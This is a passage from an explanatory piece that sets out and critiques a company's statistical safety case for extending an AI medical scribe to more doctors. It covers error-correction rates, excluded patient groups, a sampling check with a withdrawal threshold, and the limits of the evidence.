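2. The company assumes that the next 400 doctors will have similar appointments, that the scribe will make errors at the same rate, and that these doctors will correct at least 80% of them.
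3. The evidence for the 80% is an exercise with invented appointments, in which 50 doctors chosen at random from the 400 corrected 86% of the serious errors.
4. The company has no evidence about children, complications of pregnancy or appointments with an interpreter. The scribe will stay off in all of these until the company has tested it there.
5. Reviewers will check 10,000 randomly chosen notes from the new doctors in the first two months. If 15 or more contain a serious error, the company will withdraw the scribe from them. Patients will be able to read their notes and report mistakes, and the hospitals will pool these reports by type of patient and appointment.

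The drafts contain five serious errors per 1,000, so doctors have to catch four of the five, or 80%, to stay within the limit. If the new doctors correct 86%, the finished notes will have 0.7 errors per 1,000, and the check on 10,000 notes would have under a 1% chance of stopping the expansion by mistake. If they are busier or more trusting than the volunteers and correct only 60%, the rate will be 2 per 1,000, and the check would have about a 90% chance of stopping the expansion.

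Writing out this argument makes its weaknesses easier to see. The confidence interval in the claim extends slightly above the hospitals' limit, so even the volunteers' record doesn't rule out an unacceptable rate. Doctors may read notes more carefully in an exercise than at the end of a long day. The calculations also treat errors as independent, although one doctor who never reads the drafts could account for many of them.

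The company could try to calculate bounds on the risk for the groups in step 4, but without outside information the bounds would be too wide to justify switching the scribe on. Its list of uncovered strata may also be incomplete. The reviewers will see only a sample of the notes, but any patient can read her own and may notice a mistake, such as pain recorded on the wrong side. If reports of such mistakes came mostly from patients who stammer, the company would have found an uncovered stratum that it had not thought to list. It should then turn the scribe off for those patients until it has tested the scribe with them.
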